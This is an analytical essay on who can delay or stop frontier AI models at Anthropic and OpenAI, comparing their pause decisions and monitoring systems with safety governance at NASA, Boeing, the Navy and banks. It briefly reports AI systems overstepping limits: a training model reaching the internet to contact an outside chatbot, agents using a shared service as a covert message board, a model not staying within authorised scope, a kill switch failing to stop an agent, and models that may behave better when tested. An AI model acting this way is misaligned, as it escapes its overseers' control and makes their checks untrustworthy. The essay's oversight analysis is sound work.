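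Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of carrying out its scaling policy. In 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder knows the models well and has the standing to win an argument, but he also owns shares and works alongside the chief executive. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, he and the chief executive had to share any decision to proceed, and the evidence for it, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The board and the Trust could then object, but the policy did not require their approval.

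Anthropic gave the Trust, a group of people who own no shares in the company, the power to appoint a majority of its directors. The Trust can therefore influence a launch only through the directors it appoints. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Google DeepMind says the least about which individuals can delay or stop a model. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it gave examples of the bodies that approve its plans for dangerous models, including an AGI Safety Council, but outsiders could not tell from the document whose refusal would stop a launch.

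### OpenAI's board against its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) explains that a non-profit controlled the company at the time, and that most of the non-profit's directors had no financial stake in the business. The directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but no safety rule required them to do so.

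The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Salib, a law professor, takes this as a complaint about safety information. An outside law firm reviewing the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety had not caused his dismissal. On either account, the directors believed they were not getting the facts. One director, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

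More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. Many had money at stake in a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. He was back in five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Aghion and Tirole's model accounts for the directors' lack of information, but not for their dependence on employees who could leave and take most of the company's value with them. Dismissing the chief executive is also a clumsy way to stop a dangerous AI model. Delaying one release by a month would have given the staff much less reason to revolt.

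### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced that promise with a conditional one. Anthropic now undertakes to delay development only if it has a significant lead over its rivals. The delay would last until the company had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until its lead ran out:

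length of delay = the smaller of (time needed to contain the risk, size of the lead)

Suppose containing the risk takes five months and Anthropic's lead over its competitors is two months. Anthropic could resume after two months with three months of safety work still to do. A company with no lead would not have to wait. Anthropic itself estimates both its lead and the time needed to contain the risk.

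Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and it thought no company could meet the strictest security standards alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

The racing models give the last argument some support, since in Gan's main case rivals slow down only partly when one company does. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. A promise to pause matters most when keeping it is expensive, so a company that can withdraw the promise at that point gives outsiders little to rely on. The policy's amendment rule let the board approve changes after consulting the Trust, so nobody outside the company's structure had to agree. The decision cost Anthropic no revenue,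 but it removed a commitment that outsiders could have held the company to.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved Astra model

OpenAI's framework was tested on August 7, 2026, when internal results for Astra were so strong that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet tighter security requirements. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called this one of the first times an AI developer had publicly held back a model for security reasons.

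Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested the safeguards in smaller runs. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman tied the decision to a commitment to step in when capabilities begin to outpace safety.

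Astra was subject to a rule that OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The Standard reports that OpenAI described its August 7 measures as following the framework. But only part of Astra's training and testing stayed paused, because the rest already met the new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

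Whether this satisfied the rule depends on two judgements that were OpenAI's to make. The first is whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. In its Frontier Governance Framework, the company says it has treated such models as having reached it in the past. The second is whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI was still working on that standard when it first needed one. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced a rewrite only in August 2026, as Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

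The two-week pause went further than the Astra rule, because it covered other models and was also a response to the Hugging Face incident. Executives seem to have made the decision on their own judgement. Constantin notes that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, the president, explained the pause on social media. The Safety Advisory Group's advice is not public, although OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations on capability levels and safeguards.

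It is just as hard to tell how much OpenAI lost. The company said its stricter security had caused "significant costs and delays" to frontier research, but it gave no sum and did not answer Reuters' question about when the two weeks began. If they fell in a quiet period between training runs, it would have lost much less.

On September 20, a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company said the training run's monitor had detected the internet access, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

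This is better evidence of a working decision process than the August pause, because a monitor detected a problem, people acted on it, and OpenAI changed the system before restarting. In a statement about the pause, OpenAI said it had been put at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. It again published no figure, and it did not cite a rule that required stopping so much at once.

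In guidelines for reinforcement learning published on September 29, OpenAI called safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By the time it introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every task in which a model acted as an agent.

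Control Room requires the software that runs a model to get permission before the model produces output, whereas models usually run until someone acts to stop them. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission and output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, models covered by the fail-safe cannot run until it recovers. The training monitor can also trigger a stop automatically, so the staff who set its alarm threshold may have more real authority over a run than the executive who formally controls it. Much also depends on whether the people who approve safety cases can refuse one when a launch is close.

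OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the delay in November, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

A rule probably did apply here. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But the company sets that level itself and has not said who decided that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded it. OpenAI lost whatever the model would have earned from October, although customers could still buy the earlier Astra. A decision against release also leaves open whether staff may use the model internally, where it might have access to the company's own code.

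### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027, though no outside rule required it to. This is the clearest case of a company delaying training without an incident to force it. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 and said Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied with its progress by January, the Associated Press reported.

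Anthropic decided on the delay before it had public shareholders. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that the company's share prospectus of October 26 already mentioned a recent choice to delay pretraining "for more than a month". The November announcement is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave under pressure from such shareholders.

The commentary's main objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Anthropic also judges for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough. The commentary still accepts that there was a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, but the prospectus doesn't show that the delay is long enough.

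How much the delay set Anthropic back is also uncertain. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, losing six weeks of progress would be like losing about 12 weeks the year before. But Anthropic delayed only pretraining, so it could keep improving and selling the models it already had. It released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9.

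Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss. The rise doesn't show that they approved of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close.

In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company can use the model for security, alignment and safety work as soon as it has cleared the model for internal use. Mathur reports that Amodei also wants a law requiring all developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

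By a rough calculation, a 14-day wait would slow research only a little. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one did (an invented figure). During the wait, they complete 14 days' work at the old speed. With the new model, the same work would have taken 14/1.2 days, or about 11.7, so the wait sets them back by about 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would set them back by 15 days. The delay grows if each new model is a bigger improvement, so if the new model doubled their speed, a 14-day wait would set them back by seven days.

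For now, the wait is more useful as time to study a new model before that model helps build the next one. The wait's effect also depends on which jobs Anthropic counts as alignment work.

### Executive discretion or binding rules

Public accounts of the 2026 pauses and delays attribute the decisions to executives or to "the company", and mention no order from OpenAI's board committee or Anthropic's Trust. Either body may still have had influence, because a chief executive who expects a veto may act first. But outsiders have not seen an overseer stop a model that the executives wanted to release or train.

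The case for leaving these decisions to executives starts with the argument that the most serious risks are still poorly understood, and that premature rules could be badly designed and get in the way of progress. Karnofsky (2024) makes this argument in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* and proposes that companies publish rough commitments early and keep revising them, much as they do with software. He suggests judging a company by how often it revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it lists. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has an interest in the question, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

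The events of 2026 partly support him. No incident preceded Anthropic's delay, so a rule that applied only after an incident would not have caused it. OpenAI's September pause covered far more than the run that had gone wrong, and a narrow rule might have stopped only that run. Rules about public release would also not have covered the Hugging Face agents, which OpenAI was testing internally.

The same discretion also allows an executive not to stop. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would realise this. The objection is a good one, because the promise depends on the judgement of people who have spent years and billions of dollars on the belief that they can build it safely. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete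 solution".

An invented example shows when a binding rule would do better. Suppose a company must decide whether to release 100 new models, 10 of which are dangerous. A test flags 8 of the dangerous models and 18 of the 90 safe ones. Under a binding rule, the company holds back all 26. If executives can overrule the test, they use what else they know to release 12 of the 18 flagged safe models, but they also release 2 of the 8 flagged dangerous ones.

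Compared with the rule, discretion has avoided 12 needless delays and let through two more dangerous models, so it is better only if releasing one dangerous model does less expected harm than six needless delays. If a delay costs $4 billion, the break-even point is $24 billion. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, its expected cost is $20 billion, and discretion is slightly better. If the chance is 20%, the expected cost is $40 billion, and the rule is better.

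The example assumes unusually skilled executives, who release two-thirds of the safe models but only a quarter of the dangerous ones. It also assumes that they care as much about harm to strangers as about their own losses. If the company would bear only 10% of the damage, its managers might count a $40 billion expected loss to society as $4 billion, about the cost of one delay. They would overrule the test too often even with perfect information. The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest where the possible harm is very large and falls mostly on people outside the company.

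Companies have begun to ask for such rules. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warned against making such powers too broad. By November, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to stop training and internal use as well. He argued that even if most companies followed safety standards, one that didn't could endanger the public.

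Altman and Brockman made a similar proposal, OpenAI announced around the same time. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed limit on capability. OpenAI suggested basing the limits on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

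perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is harder to argue about than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But Pachocki acknowledges that companies' figures are difficult to compare, and that perplexity does not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A company could therefore build a much more dangerous model without crossing the limit. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and it did not specify who would enforce the limits.

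A rule could make waiting the default whenever a test is positive or inconclusive, and let the chief executive override it only with the board committee's agreement and a published reason. Executives would keep the flexibility that Karnofsky values, but they would have to persuade the committee before using it to go ahead. The committee would need its own technical staff. Otherwise it would usually accept the project team's advice, despite having the formal right to refuse.

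## Evidence from spaceflight, aviation, heavy industry and banking

Frontier AI companies have had few serious incidents, so they provide little evidence on whether safety staff need their own budget or whether a safety chief should report to the board. Space agencies, aircraft makers, factories and banks have run dangerous or complicated systems for decades, and investigators and statisticians have studied their failures closely.

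David Robinson thinks AI companies should learn much more from such industries. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 launches. In October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. It mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In a 2026 radio interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he said this approach had worked well for chatbots but was not nearly careful enough for agents that act in the world. He wants AI companies to build in the kind of redundancy airports have, so that a tired mechanic can tick the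 wrong box without causing a crash.

Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever worked on making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint reported that it is also working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 support its claim about pausing, but the Hugging Face break-in is hard to reconcile with its claim that its models don't outgrow its ability to manage and secure them. The reply doesn't address Robinson's point about expertise. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called that criticism "substantial and correct" in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces.

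An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" defended iterative deployment by arguing that if more powerful models turn out to be too dangerous, the company will have learned this by releasing the earlier ones. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now regrets helping to popularise iterative deployment. He still thinks companies should learn from real use, but says, rightly it seems, that releasing a model with flaws they already know about only speeds up the release.

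*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case from research on disasters. (AUC is a common score for how well a model tells two kinds of case apart.) The paper argues that safety is a property of a whole system of people, incentives and machines, and that an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. It recommends senior safety posts, rewards for relentless critics, and reviews after near misses. Its examples include the Challenger space shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed patients. All of these ended badly, but rushed work and weak controls are probably also common in organisations that never have a disaster. The examples therefore show how such habits can cause harm, but not how much they raise the risk.

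### NASA's safety staff before Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in causing the accident.

NASA told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board found a much weaker system. The shuttle programme decided how much safety work to buy from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' funding depended on the people they were supposed to check. The shuttle programme manager had only one person on his safety staff. At the Johnson Space Center, one manager held four safety roles at once and was expected to independently assess his own activities.

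When safety staff disagreed with the programme's analysis, they could approve it anyway or argue against it in a meeting where programme staff usually had more information. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, safety staff had little real authority and often little formal authority.

During Columbia's flight, a group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures of the wing. The Board considered the team well led and expert enough for the job, but the team had a vague mandate and little direct contact with the managers in charge. Before any analysis began, those managers had decided the foam was a maintenance problem. They spent at least as much time checking that people followed the proper channels as finding out why they wanted pictures.

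The managers also assumed, without studying the question, that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. A later study for the Board concluded that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible.

After the Challenger explosion in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created the office that July but gave its head no such authority, and safety work elsewhere in the agency still depended on other programmes for money. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990, and an internal review again criticised the lack of independence in 1999. In 2002, a task force proposed giving safety staff one of three "keys" needed for a launch. An AI company that announces a safety committee after an incident could repeat NASA's 1986 response if it doesn't also change who controls money and decisions.

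### The independent technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted a new Technical Engineering Authority to take over several decisions from the shuttle programme. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The authority would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could grant waivers, which are permission to fly without meeting a standard. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

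The Board based this partly on organisations that already separated technical decisions from schedules. One was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That is strong evidence of a low accident rate. If the true rate had been one in 1,800 reactor-years, there would have been only about a 5% chance of no accidents. But the record doesn't show how much of the success came from independent oversight, because the Navy also had careful training, stable designs and unusually secure funding.

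The Board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks launches for the US Air Force. Launches it reviewed failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Independent review may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups may also have differed in their rockets, payloads and spending on preparation.

NASA did create a technical authority. It first gave the role to its Chief Engineer, who appointed specialists to exercise it, and later moved much of the work to the engineering departments of its centres, outside the programme's chain of command. In June 2006, before the second flight since the accident, the Chief Engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned some of the foam on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, overruled them. He argued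 that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would increase schedule pressure later. The two men accepted his decision, and the flight went safely.

In 2003, the engineers' worries never reached the top as a clear recommendation to act. Three years later, the head of the agency knew exactly what he was overruling and had to give his reasons. This was a real improvement, but it fell short of a third key because the technical authority could object to the launch but not stop it.

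The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. Two of the first 113 had ended in disaster. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been

(111/113)^22 ≈ 68%

so the later record says very little about whether the reforms worked.

### Boeing's delegated certification

A regulator had the legal power to refuse the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each crash began when a sensor gave a false reading to MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual did not explain the software.

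The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' own employees to check that designs meet its rules. For the 737 MAX, Boeing selected, managed and paid the employees who acted for the FAA. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of a House of Representatives committee, describes cases in which these employees knew of problems and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

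Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus had launched a more efficient rival, the A320neo. The programme's managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and judged that the result could be catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis still assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds.

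Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the software's good record on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways. Companies may be tempted to make the same argument about an AI model by relying on tests of its predecessor or of the same model with different tools.

The committee report deserves some caution because one party's staff wrote it, but a separate review by aviation authorities from several countries also found that the FAA did not understand MCAS well enough to assess it independently. In the previous section's terms, the FAA had formal authority and Boeing had most of the real authority.

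After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate, though. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to repeat their work. American airlines also went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash while delegation was in wide use. So the MAX is better evidence against letting a company choose and manage its own inspectors than against using inspectors who know the company well. Congress took a similar view in 2020, when it required the FAA to approve each employee who does this work and prohibited companies from interfering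 with them.

Boeing still had safety problems after the law passed. In January 2024, a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Weeks later, an expert review ordered by Congress found that senior managers and other employees still had very different views of the company's safety culture.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It describes how people in an organisation gradually come to accept warning signs that their own standards once ruled out. Challenger exploded because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and flew again. They then started the next analysis from the new, higher level of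 acceptable damage.

Most of the people in Vaughan's account were following the rules, and they had reviews, data and signed approvals. That makes it more disturbing than a story about reckless managers. A company could therefore document every decision properly and still lower its standards a little each time.

The shuttle's designers had not intended foam to hit the vehicle at all. But after 22 years of foam strikes that hadn't destroyed a shuttle, managers had come to see them as a repair job between flights. They had grown used to the strikes, and they also overestimated how much the safe record proved. If each strike had a 3% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of 100 harmless strikes in a row would still be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A record of 100 harmless strikes therefore can't rule out a 3% risk per strike, which no airline would tolerate.

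The decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to let the ExploitGym run continue on June 27, 2026 somewhat resembles normalisation, but it was one decision made under time pressure, and normalisation takes many. A company's old thresholds would provide better evidence. If a behaviour stopped a run one year and only created a routine ticket the next, an outsider should ask what the company had learned in between to suggest that the behaviour was less dangerous.

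### High reliability and normal accidents

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than their work should produce. These included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company. Their work became known as the *high-reliability* school. They found that even the most junior person on a carrier's deck could halt flight operations. They also found that people trained constantly, that several people checked the same thing, and that whoever knew most could take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank.

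Charles Perrow had already given the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies have *complex interactions*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways operators can't foresee or quickly understand, and they are *tightly coupled*, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow doubted that an organisation could both let people on the spot improvise, as complexity requires, and keep strict central control, as tight coupling requires. The high-reliability researchers replied that aircraft carriers manage both by switching between them as conditions change.

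Each side chose cases that suited its theory. The Berkeley researchers started with organisations that had done well, and Perrow with ones that had failed. Both theories are also hard to disprove, because the Berkeley researchers can say that any organisation that has an accident was not highly reliable, and Perrow can say that one without an accident may still have one. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tried a harder test using the history of American nuclear weapons, whose good safety record should have favoured the Berkeley view. He found enough near misses to side mostly with Perrow.

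The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on both the high-reliability school and Perrow. It thought NASA needed the high-reliability school's belief that people can prevent accidents, because managers who believe accidents are inevitable might accept risks they could have removed. But it also accepted Perrow's warning that extra layers of protection add complexity and are not always the best choice.

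That warning bears on Robinson's call for redundancy. Suppose three safeguards each fail 1% of the time (all the numbers here are invented). If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

Now suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that defeats all three at once. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, a thousand times higher than without that event, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change it. An AI company could easily create such a weakness by using one model as the agent, the monitor and the reviewer of the monitor's alerts. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes Robinson's demand for "layers of redundancy", but the value of those layers depends mainly on how much their causes of failure differ.

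By Perrow's measures, the Hugging Face incident was complex, since nobody had foreseen that the agents would use a shared service as a message board. But AI research is more loosely coupled than many of the technologies Perrow worried about, as long as the company can still reach every copy of the model. If Control Room works as OpenAI describes, staff can stop a job quickly, and stopping it endangers nobody, whereas a reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions an incident, from before Control Room, in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

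### Safety climate and injuries

*Safety culture* means the shared attitudes and habits that determine how seriously people in an organisation take safety. It is hard to measure directly, so researchers usually survey workers about *safety climate*, which is what workers think their managers expect and reward. A typical question is whether a supervisor would accept a delay to do a job safely.

*Workplace Safety* (2009), a meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, combined about 90 studies of many kinds of work. When researchers averaged the answers of everyone in a work group, the correlation between safety climate and accidents or injuries was about −0.39 after correcting for measurement error. When they used individuals' own answers, it was only about −0.14.

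Suppose we divide workplaces into halves by climate and again by injuries. With a correlation of −0.39 between the two divisions, about 30% of the workplaces with the better climate would be in the high-injury half, compared with 70% of the others. With −0.14, the figures would be 43% and 57%. The group figure is substantial for this kind of research, and it suggests that surveying whole teams about safety is better than relying on the impressions of one or two people.

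But injuries may be the cause of a poor safety climate rather than the result, since people who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to think less of their employer's commitment to safety. Many of the studies used surveys about the current safety climate and past injuries, which makes this explanation hard to rule out.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus et al., 2010) separated studies that measured safety climate before the injuries occurred from those that measured it afterwards. Injuries predicted an organisation's later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Climate still predicted later injuries to some extent, so it may affect safety, but a simple correlation will exaggerate how much. The prediction was weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods, perhaps because the survey had gone out of date. Some surveys also inflated the relationship by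 including questions about things other than climate. Of the parts of safety climate, workers' view of their managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

AI companies could run such surveys cheaply, and the findings give some reason to take employees' reported doubts about their executives seriously. But these studies mostly count falls, cuts and strains, and a company heading for disaster can have few of these, as Transocean did. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, the former secretary of state, concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe. The Columbia Board saw a similar split at NASA, where it thought shop-floor practices were effective but the system-level safety programme was flawed.

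### Risk officers in banks

Banks resemble AI companies in some ways that refineries don't. Before 2008, they sold new products whose losses had been recorded for only a short time, and paid people well for growth. Many also had a chief risk officer, whose job was to limit what the profitable departments could do.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied just over 70 large American bank holding companies in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They built an index of how much standing each bank's risk managers had. The index covered whether the chief risk officer was an executive and among the five best-paid people, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during it. From 1995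 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had no clear relationship with performance, and some had a negative one. One plausible reason is that ordinary good governance serves shareholders, many of whom wanted more risk before the crisis.

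Neither study assigned risk officers to banks at random, and a cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad loans for other reasons. An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Take 50 cautious banks that each lose 2% in a crisis and 50 bold ones that each lose 6%. Suppose risk officers have no effect at all, but 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a powerful one:

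average loss with a powerful officer = (40 × 2% + 10 × 6%) / 50 = 2.8%

average loss without one = (10 × 2% + 40 × 6%) / 50 = 5.2%

The officers appear to cut losses almost in half even though they have no effect. Banks do seem to have such lasting differences. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz found in *This Time Is the Same* (2012) that banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again a decade later.

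The studies could also understate the benefit, if banks that know they are taking big risks hire strong officers to manage them. Ellul and Yerramilli measured their index a year before the outcome, which makes it less likely that losses caused the change in risk management. It doesn't rule out that a new chief executive promoted the risk officer and cut risky lending at the same time.

Since 2014, American regulators have required the risk officers of large banks to report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. The rule could provide a better test because the banks did not choose it, but it covered the largest banks together, leaving few similar banks to compare them with.

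The bank evidence supports giving an AI company's safety chief high pay, executive rank and a direct line to the board. But the bank studies measured losses that fell mostly on the banks and their owners. A safety chief may have much less success arguing for the safety of people outside the company than for the interests of its shareholders.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Kroll and colleagues write that AI systems are less novel and less resistant to assessment than people claim, and they reject the debate about existential risk as a distraction from real systems. Their argument is strong for failures like Anthropic's open internet connection, which had little to do with the nature of AI. It is weaker for models that may behave better when they recognise a test, as Robinson himself warns. A century of experience with machines offers little guidance on this problem, because a cracked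 seal performs no better when an engineer is watching.

Robinson doesn't claim that it does. He told Ezra Klein that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering one, because nobody yet knows how to do it. In his essay he asks for both new science and experts from other fields. Mowshowitz agrees with both requests but thinks a culture modelled on airports would solve today's problems but not be enough for much more capable systems.

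NASA's technical authority is harder to copy at an AI company because its main power was to own the standards and grant waivers, and AI lacks settled standards. The Navy can specify what a submarine's pipes and hull must withstand, then have a separate office verify it. An AI company can do something similar for network isolation, logging and access to weights, but it has no comparable specification for how honest a model must be. An independent authority would therefore have to make judgements about honesty that the project team could reasonably dispute, so it would need good researchers of its own even more than NASA's did.

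AI companies also change much faster. The shuttle flew for 30 years. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight, and his staff record the reason for every technical requirement. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one year at a time, and a requirement written for one model may make no sense for the next. Recording the reasons is therefore more useful at an AI company, because someone has to work out which rules still apply. But an AI company can't slowly build up experience with one design, which is what made the Navy's record possible.

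Aviation improved by studying many crashes, but AI companies have too few serious incidents to learn the same way. Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year, reforms its procedures and has five the next year. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, it would see five or fewer about 7% of the time. It would also have replaced most of its models by then. Waiting for even one example of the worst harms would be unacceptable.

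Airlines have partly solved this problem by collecting reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. An AI version would need the same protection, since few employees will describe their own errors if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

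## Outside audits, ratings and law

The reporting system for pilots works partly because an outsider, NASA, runs it. Outsiders can also change what an AI company does with its safety resources. An auditor with access to job records can check whether a safety team received the chips that managers promised it. A fine, a lost customer or a higher insurance premium gives managers a reason to switch on a monitor they already own. A regulator who can block a launch takes the decision away from people who would lose money by delaying. But outsiders can't make research succeed, so these methods do little to reduce the resources that go into failed experiments.

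### Grading the promises

Outsiders can check a safety framework only if it commits the company to something definite. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The total score gives equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the people who do this work.

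A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 50% if the framework covers it decently but with important gaps, and 100% if the coverage is exemplary. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider".

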